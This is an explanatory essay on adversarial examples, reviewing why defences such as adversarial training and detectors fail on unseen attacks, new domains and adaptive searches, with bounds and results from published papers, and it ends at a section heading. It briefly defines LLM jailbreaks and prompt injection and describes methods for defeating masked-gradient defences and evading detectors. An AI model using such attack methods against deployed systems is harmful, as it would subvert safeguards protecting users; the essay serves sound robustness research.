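# Why defences against adversarial attacks may fail on new attacks and in new domains, and what can be guaranteed

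## Attacks, defences and three ways the test can differ from the training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. A defence is any change to a model, its training or the software around it that is meant to stop such inputs from causing errors. Its builders test it against the attacks they know, on the data they have, but its users will meet other attacks and other data. Researchers can assess how much of the measured protection remains under those conditions partly by experiment and partly by proving bounds on it.

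OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) includes a photograph of a black swan in which each pixel's colour values have been changed by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person can still classify the picture, but a standard neural network gets it wrong with high confidence. For a language model, the input is text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the model will carry it out. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much two prompts differ, which is probably a large part of why most of the theory is about images.

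### The attack set and the two risks

Write $f$ for a classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $D$ for the distribution from which the data come. A loss $\ell$ scores each prediction, and in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The standard risk is the average loss:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(f(x),y).$$

The attack set $B(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ from which the attacker may choose. In the definition that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, use, it can be any set at all so long as it contains $x$ itself. The adversarial risk replaces every input by the worst member of its attack set:

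$$R_B(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

Since $x$ belongs to $B(x)$, the adversarial risk is never below the standard risk. With the 0/1 loss, $1-R_B(f)$ is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that $f$ still classifies correctly whatever alteration the attacker picks. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker chooses the alteration separately for each input but does not choose the inputs themselves, which are still drawn from $D$.

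For images, the usual attack sets are balls. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with 3,072 entries in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image contains every image in which no entry differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ ball uses straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's reference leaderboard, sets the CIFAR-10 radii at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

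Neither of these two balls contains the other, so a model that is safe in one is not necessarily safe in the other. Moving all 3,072 entries by 8/255 stays inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but the straight-line distance is about 1.74, which is far outside the $\ell_2$ ball. Moving a single entry by 0.5 stays inside the $\ell_2$ ball but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit for each entry.

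### Training and testing both depend on a search

The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For the inner one they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls the result back into the ball if it has left it:

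$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. The network then trains on the altered images as if they were ordinary data, and the alterations for the next batch are computed against the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this way of descending on the outer problem if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway, and they relied on that.

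The inner problem has many local maxima, and PGD is not guaranteed to reach the highest. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But the test accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% under the seven-step search to 45.8% under a twenty-step search of the same ball.

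For many other defences, the weak point was the search for adversarial inputs. An attack may miss the worst point in $B(x)$, so the risk it measures is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can score well because it has few bad points or because its bad points are hard to find, and the score alone doesn't show which. Uesato and colleagues ran a search that needs no gradients against a defence called PixelDefend, and its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 75% in its original evaluation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

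The field addresses this with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four searches that need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their step size when progress stalls. One of these maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that stays the same when all the model's output scores are multiplied by a constant. The second loss helps because a very confident model has a cross-entropy gradient of almost exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow even though the model's decisions are no safer. The third search, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients. On one network, robust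 accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy search alone and 40.22% under all four. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard scored with AutoAttack. Computing the exact robust accuracy in an $\ell_p$ ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Attacks such as AutoAttack instead search for adversarial examples and can miss some, so the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound. Lower bounds need certificates, which are proofs about a model's output on a given input.

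### Better search, new attack set, new domain

A claim that a defence "fails on new attacks" can describe at least three different situations. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter released a small network, adversarially trained against the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, that has been tested in all three. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the following results for it.

| Test | Attack set | Data | Correct |
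|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% |
| Better search (AutoAttack) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 43.2% |
| New attack set | average over six unseen attacks | CIFAR-10 | 24.8% |
| New domain | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | average over shifted data | 25.3% |

The better search lowers the figure by 3.4 points because the original 46.6% was too high. The network and its task have not changed, so the remedy is a better test.

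The test on new attack sets uses six attacks: an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 12/255, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, changes of colour, small spatial distortions, PPGD and LPA. PPGD and LPA both bound the change by a learned measure of how similar two images look, with the same limit, so they search the same set in different ways. Even this average therefore mixes, to a small extent, a change of search method with a change of attack set. The 43.2% is a fair figure for the ball it refers to, but it does not measure what happens outside that ball.

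In the new domain the ball keeps its shape and size but surrounds different images. Li and colleagues used four other collections of photographs and pictures of the same kinds of object, and 15 corruptions such as fog, blur and noise at five levels of severity. Part of the loss occurs even without an attack, as accuracy drops from 83.3% to 64.9%. The attack also succeeds more often. About 52% of the images that the network gets right survive it on the original data, compared with about 39% on the shifted data (taking the ratio of the averages). For these runs Li and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with a faster search, which gives 43.3% accuracy under attack on the original test, so the change of tool accounts for almost none of the loss.

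The best performer on CIFAR-10 in the same study, a much larger network from Wang and colleagues, loses more percentage points of robust accuracy than the old, small network. Its robust accuracy is 70.7% on the original test, 35.8% against the unseen attacks and 44.4% on the shifted data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it fifth on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### Splitting the gap

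Let $A$ be the attack set that a defence trained for and $A'$ the one it meets in use. During training one can at best know $\hat R_A(f)$, the average worst-case loss over the training examples. What matters in use is $R_{A'}(f)$. Dai and colleagues split the difference in two:

$$R_{A'}(f)-\hat R_A(f)=\underbrace{R_{A'}(f)-R_A(f)}_{\text{attack-set part}}+\underbrace{R_A(f)-\hat R_A(f)}_{\text{sampling part}}.$$

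The sampling part is the step from the training examples to the whole population when the set of attacks stays the same. This is the usual subject of learning theory, and several earlier papers give bounds for it.

If $A$ contains $A'$, the attack-set part is at most zero. For each input $x$, $A'(x)$ is a subset of $A(x)$, so the maximum loss over $A'(x)$ cannot exceed the maximum over $A(x)$, and averaging over inputs preserves the inequality. A defender who prepared for a stronger attacker than the one they face therefore needs only the sampling bound.

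Now let $A'$ strictly contain $A$. The same argument shows that the attack-set part is at least zero, but it gives no upper limit. Suppose the inputs lie so far apart that their $A'$ sets do not overlap. Take a classifier that, for every $x$, is right everywhere in $A(x)$ but wrong at one extra point of $A'(x)$. Under the 0/1 loss, its risk is 0 against $A$ and 1 against $A'$, which is the largest possible gap. A second classifier that is right everywhere in $A'(x)$ has risk 0 against both. Measurements inside $A$ cannot distinguish these two classifiers, even with unlimited data. A useful bound therefore requires a further assumption about the model or about how $A'$ relates to $A$. Dai and colleagues prove a bound in terms of variation, the expected largest distance between the model's features for two inputs from the same attack set.

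Attack sets that only overlap, like the two balls above, fit the same scheme if we replace $A'$ with the union of $A$ and $A'$, which strictly contains $A$ and so cannot lower the risk. Dai and colleagues test this way, and their results show that the risk can stay the same or rise sharply. A ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) with $\ell_\infty$ training at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 47.47% on its own attack set. Adding a recolouring attack leaves the accuracy unchanged, widening the radius to 12/255 lowers it to 28.09%, and adding spatial distortions instead lowers it to 4.38%.

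The split leaves out the search and the domain, but both fit into the same sum. Training does not compute $\hat R_A$; it computes the lower figure $\hat R_A^{\mathrm{PGD}}$ that its search happens to find. And the data in use may come from a target domain $T$ instead of the source domain $S$. Writing the domain as a superscript,

$$R^{T}_{A'}-\hat R_A^{\mathrm{PGD}}=\underbrace{R^{T}_{A'}-R^{S}_{A'}}_{\text{domain}}+\underbrace{R^{S}_{A'}-R^{S}_{A}}_{\text{attack set}}+\underbrace{R^{S}_{A}-\hat R_A}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\hat R_A-\hat R_A^{\mathrm{PGD}}}_{\text{search}}.$$

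This holds simply because the middle terms cancel, and it shows that bounding one term does not bound the others. The search term is never negative, but the domain term can be, because a new domain may be easier than the old one. Bounds on the domain term usually involve a domain divergence, which measures how well a class of models can distinguish source inputs from target inputs.

### What counts as a guarantee

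A guarantee here means a statement that specifies its assumptions, the quantity it bounds, and its scope, which is the set of inputs, attacks and models it applies to. Leaving out any of these makes a result sound stronger than it is.

Mądry and colleagues claim that a small adversarial loss guarantees that "no allowed attack will fool the network". This assumes that the loss is the true inner maximum, and a small loss at the points PGD found is only evidence that the maximum is small. The loss is also an average over inputs, so a small value can still leave some inputs open to attack. Under cross-entropy, a misclassified input has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the share of inputs that an allowed attack can flip is at most $R_A/\ln 2$. This bound is zero only if the risk $R_A$ is zero, and no CIFAR-10 network described above comes close to that. The claim covers only attacks inside $A$ and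 an average over $D$, so errors caused by an attacker with a larger set, or by fog in front of a camera, would not contradict it.

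## Why training on known attacks leaves other attacks open

Adversarial training changes a network only through the altered images that its search returns. For each training image, PGD finds one point in the attack set $A(x)$ used in training, and the update lowers the loss at that point. The loss usually falls at nearby points too, because a network's output tends to vary smoothly over short distances. At points the search never comes near, the loss can stay high, and the network's output can still change very steeply in directions that the training attack does not use.

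A linear classifier shows the effect exactly. It multiplies each entry of the input by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by the sign of the sum. An attacker who can change every entry by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the sum by up to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the largest shift is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, where the sizes of all the changes may add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best to change only the entry with the largest weight in absolute value, which shifts the sum by $\varepsilon$ times that value.

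For inputs with 3,072 entries, one such classifier might have a weight of 1 on a single entry and 0 on the rest, while another has a weight of $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$ on every entry. An $\ell_2$ attacker can shift the output of both equally far. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the output of the spread-out classifier 55 times as far as that of the concentrated one, and the reverse is true for an $\ell_1$ attacker. If the two do equally well on clean data, with equal margins, training against $\ell_\infty$ changes will favour the concentrated classifier, which is the worse choice against $\ell_1$ changes.

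### The shapes of the balls

The standard CIFAR-10 balls differ in the same way, and neither contains the other. The sign steps of PGD push many entries to their limits, towards the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, so much of the training uses images far outside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, which an $\ell_2$ attacker cannot reach. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 0.5 changes each entry by only 2.3/255 if it is spread evenly over the image, but by the full 8/255 that the $\ell_\infty$ ball allows if it is spread over 254 entries, about 8% of the image. If it is confined to a single entry, it changes that entry by far more than 8/255, and $\ell_\infty$ training never includes an image like that.

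Enlarging one ball until it contains the other does little to solve the problem. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ ball that contains the $\ell_2$ ball has radius 0.5. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, every $\ell_\infty$ ball of that size around an image contains the uniform mid-grey picture. A classifier that was robust around both a cat image and a ship image would have to label the grey picture as both a cat and a ship, which is impossible.

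The geometry makes failure on other attacks possible, but we have to measure whether a network actually fails. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a ResNet-18 against an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.03, slightly smaller than the standard one. Its accuracy was 50.7% against attacks within that ball and 57.3% against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.5, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. The mismatch between the two balls therefore does little harm at these radii. Against $\ell_1$ attacks of radius 12, which can change twelve entries from 0 to 1, the same network's accuracy was only 16.0%.

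The size of an attack's changes to an image matters as well as their shape. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports 19.2% accuracy for an $\ell_\infty$-trained network and 47.8% for an $\ell_2$-trained one. Attacks that do not work by adding small amounts to pixels can reduce accuracy further. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network fell to 4.8% under StAdv, which slightly bends the image. A network trained on StAdv kept 53.9% accuracy against it, but 0.1% against $\ell_\infty$ changes.

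### A trade-off between attack types

Training on every attack type at once cannot always produce a classifier that resists them all. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, for some data, no classifier can resist two ordinary attack types together.

The example has two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each following a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\alpha$. With $d=3072$ and $\alpha=2$, $\eta$ is 0.036, so a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all $d$ weak features gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

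Which features are safe to rely on depends on the attacker. A classifier that looks only at $x_0$ withstands any $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 1, but an $\ell_1$ attacker can spend the whole budget on $x_0$ and flip it. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands that $\ell_1$ attacker easily, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$ and turn the evidence round. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem covers all classifiers, including those that mix both kinds of feature. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ radius of 2,

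$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\infty}(f)+R_{1}(f)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

A classifier that always answers $+1$ already achieves one half.

To prove this bound, suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attacker takes inputs of class $+1$ and lowers every weak feature by $2\eta$. The weak features now have mean $-\eta$, and $x_0$ is still $+1$ with probability $p_0$. Suppose the $\ell_1$ attacker takes inputs of class $-1$ and reverses the sign of $x_0$, an $\ell_1$ change of exactly 2. Here too, the weak features have mean $-\eta$, and $x_0$ is $+1$ with probability $p_0$. The two attacks produce the same distribution from opposite classes, so any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes exchanged, and averaging the four error rates gives the bound.

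Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They arranged the example's features in a grid, where an attacker can use the rotations and shifts to move $x_0$ to any of $N$ places and so hide it among the weak features. The bound is then one half minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

These distributions are much simpler than photographs, and the conflict was far milder on real images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 2000/255. A network trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone scored 71.0% against it, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either type for each image. Training on whichever attack did more damage to each image raised the latter figure to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, the best possible figure would have been 66.2%, which a network specialised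 in $\ell_1$ attacks achieved against them, so resisting both types lowered accuracy by about five points. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, and the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise because they fail to learn features that withstand both attacks.

A network that withstands each of two attack types can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the perturbation budget between a rotation and pixel changes. The accuracy of their jointly trained networks fell from 65.7% against the worse of the two attacks to 56.0% against the mixture on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that such a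 mixture of $\ell_p$ changes is no stronger than the worse of its parts against a linear classifier, since networks are close to linear near the data.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found a much larger effect in undefended networks when they combined adversarial patches (printed patterns that an attacker can stick on an object) with ordinary image noise. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.08% on clean images to 29.78% with a patch and 3.40% with both a patch and Gaussian noise. Some of that last drop probably comes from the noise alone. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, still scored 68.23% under the combination, but the patches were optimised against three other networks, so this is a weaker test of the transformer than of the ResNet.

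### Choosing a wider set

If the conflict on real images costs only a few points, training on a union of attack sets is worth doing, and the practical difficulty is the search. Tramèr and Boneh had two methods. One runs a separate search in each ball and trains on the worst result, and the other trains on all the results. Maini and colleagues pointed out that each search then stays in its own ball and cannot use the room that the others provide. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, keeps a single altered image. At each step it tries one move for each ball, pulls each candidate back into the corresponding ball, keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss and continues from there. Their CIFAR-10 results were:

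| Training attack | No attack | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three searches | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three searches | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

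Compared with the specialised network, multi steepest descent loses less than three points of accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ ball and triples the accuracy against the worst of the three attacks. It was also easier to tune. On MNIST it exceeded 50% accuracy in about 40% of the training configurations that Maini and colleagues tried, while training on the worst of three separate searches exceeded even 40% in only a tenth of them. But someone still has to specify the attacks in advance, and training takes more computation as the number of attacks grows.

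Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid the list. They argued that the defender really cares about every change that a person would not notice, and they approximated this set with a learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS. To compute it, one runs both images through a network, normalises the activations in each layer, strings them together into one long vector $\phi(x)$ and takes the straight-line distance:

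$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2 .$$

Perceptual adversarial training is adversarial training with the attack set $\{x' : d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}$, where $d$ is the LPIPS distance, a measure of how different two images look. To check this measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Ordinary $\ell_p$ distances vary widely between attacks that are about equally visible, so a single $\ell_p$ ball large enough to cover them all would be far too big to train on.

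Tests on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of a large photograph collection, measured accuracy against the worst of five attacks: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, bending, recolouring and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. Perceptual training gave 32.5% accuracy without using any of the five, while training on $\ell_\infty$ gave 0.5% and training on $\ell_2$ gave 12.3%. On CIFAR-10, where the tests left out the JPEG attack, the best perceptual variant reached 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the worst of all four attacks. That variant was less accurate than the $\ell_\infty$-trained network on clean images (71.6% compared with 86.8%) and under $\ell_\infty$ attack (28.7% compared with 49.0%).

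The perceptually trained networks were not robust even to attacks within the set they were trained against. When Laidlaw and colleagues ran their strongest perceptual search, the accuracy of even the best networks fell to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The risk on a wide attack set is an upper limit on the risk for every set inside it, but here that limit is about 98% on ImageNet-100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Bounds of this kind do not explain the gain measured against the five other attacks. The perceptual set also excludes noticeable changes, such as patches.

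All three papers are several years old. Dai and colleagues later added a penalty on variation to the training loss, with its own bound, and larger networks have raised accuracy on unseen attacks. Still, the strong CIFAR-10 network from Wang and colleagues described earlier lost about half its robust accuracy when Li and colleagues tested it on unseen attacks. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* listed the failure to transfer across attack sets among the main limits of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to large models and a loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

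### Defences that defeat the search

The failures above involved adversarial examples outside the attack set that the defender had trained for, or networks that were plainly weak inside it. A defence can also look strong inside its own attack set because the search for adversarial examples fails there. Adversarial training can cause this, since its loss falls when the search stops finding adversarial examples as well as when the model becomes more robust. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist.

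Tramèr and Boneh explained how ordinary adversarial training produces this on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly 0 (black). A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 learns first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds roughly 0.3. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold, so the filter removes the attack completely, but an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can exceed it by changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. However, the filter's gradient at a black pixel is exactly zero, so a gradient search cannot detect that a larger change would have an effect.

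When Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three attack types together, the network used the same filters. It seemed to resist gradient-based attacks of every type, but its accuracy was only 52% once they added attacks that need no gradients. Maini and colleagues similarly found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_1$ PGD did reasonably well against that attack, but its accuracy was only 7.9% against their full collection of $\ell_1$ attacks.

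Other defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which this happens and an attack for each:

- A defence may include a step without a usable derivative, such as a filter $g$ that cleans the image before classification. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but when computing gradients pretends that $g$ leaves the image unchanged. Since $g(x)\approx x$, the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.
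- A defence may transform the image at random, so that a gradient from one run says little about the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A defence may run a long optimisation loop on the image first, and the gradient then vanishes or explodes on its way back through the loop. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave alone, and so does not need to go back through it.

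Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors all claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the attack set chosen in each defence's own paper. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, 5% for another, 9% for PixelDefend (which Uesato and colleagues had also broken), and 55% for the last. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

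They also listed symptoms that would be impossible if the search were working properly. A one-step attack may beat a many-step attack, or an attacker who cannot see inside the model may beat one who can. Random sampling in the ball may find adversarial examples that gradient search misses. A larger radius may not give the attacker more successes. An attacker with no limit on the radius may sometimes fail, even though they could replace the image with a different one.

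Researchers who proposed defences responded by designing attacks against their own work, known as adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences gave no extra robustness. The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers.

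Tramèr and colleagues found several recurring mistakes. Many authors reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a loss that did not track misclassification well, so even an image that maximised the loss could still be classified correctly. Some combined their defence with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, and the result was often less robust than adversarial training alone. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

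AutoAttack is a standard test suite that runs its searches automatically, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein found that where some of its searches failed badly, at least one other always worked well. The RobustBench leaderboard has a separate entry for defences that need an attack of their own. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of searches too. It describes a leaderboard of more than 120 defences that gives both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each. These methods narrow the gap between the measured and the true risk, but only for one attack set.

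### Detectors and held-out attacks

A defence can try to detect altered images and abstain, rather than classify them correctly. Detectors often score very well on attacks that their builders held back from training. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) represents each image both as the feature vector of an ordinary network and as a copy with altered pixel values. To make the copy, it writes each pixel value as a whole number and uses a secret bit for that pixel to choose the prime number just below or just above it. For example, 0.38 is written as 38 and becomes 37 or 41, which stand for 0.37 and 0.41. The detector finds the image's neighbours in both representations, uses six numbers to summarise how much the two sets of neighbours differ, and passes these numbers to a small classifier.

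In one test, Kaul and colleagues trained that classifier on images from only two attacks, PGD and FGSM (which takes a single gradient step), then tested it on four others. It distinguished clean from attacked images with 97.5% accuracy for the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for the smallest change that fools the model), 93.5% for Square Attack, 95.5% for spatial distortions and 95% for patches. Most errors were false alarms. For patches, it caught every attacked image, but a tenth of the images it flagged were clean. If half the test images were clean, which fits the accuracy figure, it flagged about one clean image in ten.

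*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a much simpler detector, which computes 51 image statistics such as the share of high-frequency detail. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% on attacks it had trained on and 86.17% to 99.6% on others. The detector that does best on familiar attacks may not do best on new ones. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests of patch detectors, features from VGG16, an older image network, worked best when the same patches appeared in training and testing, but features from a vision transformer worked best on new patches.

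None of these held-out attacks is adaptive. Each searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong, without also optimising to evade the detector. High detection accuracy on them therefore shows that different attacks that ignore the detector leave similar traces. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools the classifier without leaving those traces, and the held-out test doesn't measure how hard that is.

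Kaul and colleagues did run attacks of this second kind. Their attacker maximises

$$\ell(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[C(x',x;b)\big],$$

where $C$ measures how far the features of the altered image $x'$ are from those of the original $x$ in both representations, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The attacker does not know the secret bits $b$ and averages over guesses. Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. This is better evidence than the held-out test, but the attack is probably not the strongest available. The penalty keeps $x'$ close to $x$ in the very features from which the classifier takes its decision, and so works against the misclassification that the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues had more success against many detectors by doing the opposite, choosing a clean image from another class and matching its features.

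The proof mentioned in the paper's title does not close this gap either. Kaul and colleagues prove that the disagreement between the two neighbourhoods is at least a multiple of $(\gamma-D)_+^2$, where $\gamma$ is the difference in distance between the image's nearer and farther neighbours in the ordinary feature space, $D$ is the width of its neighbourhood in the prime-number space, and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. If an attacker finds an image for which $\gamma$ is no larger than $D$, the bound is zero, so the proof does not guarantee any disagreement.

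A theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also gives a general reason to doubt very high detection figures. Any detector that is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ can be used to build a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. Here, a detector is robust if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$.

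The construction runs the detector on an image $\hat x$ and uses the label if it returns one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the construction searches the ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around $\hat x$ for any image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. Suppose $\hat x$ is an altered version of a clean image $x$ at a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search will find an image, because $x$ itself lies in the ball and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$, by the triangle inequality, so a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ must have labelled it correctly. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

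The search in the middle step is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can use this construction to build a working classifier, but researchers can use the result to check claims about detectors. Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, though it may be very slow. The best known classifier in 2021 had about 79% at that radius without extra training data. Researchers know of no way to gain that much robustness from more computing time, although unlimited time might make it possible. The evidence suggests that the obstacle is a shortage of data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

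Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely. For detectors with certificates, the results closely matched the theory. One recent CIFAR-10 detector had a provable error within three percentage points of what the construction gives from the best certified classifier. The check applies only to worst-case claims, so it can't be used to judge claims about accuracy on held-out attacks.

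Because the construction works for any distance measure and any classifier, limits on what classifiers can achieve also apply to detectors at twice the radius. These limits include the trade-off between robustness to $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes in Tramèr and Boneh's example, so a defender cannot avoid it by letting the model abstain.

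## A bound for attacks stronger than those trained on

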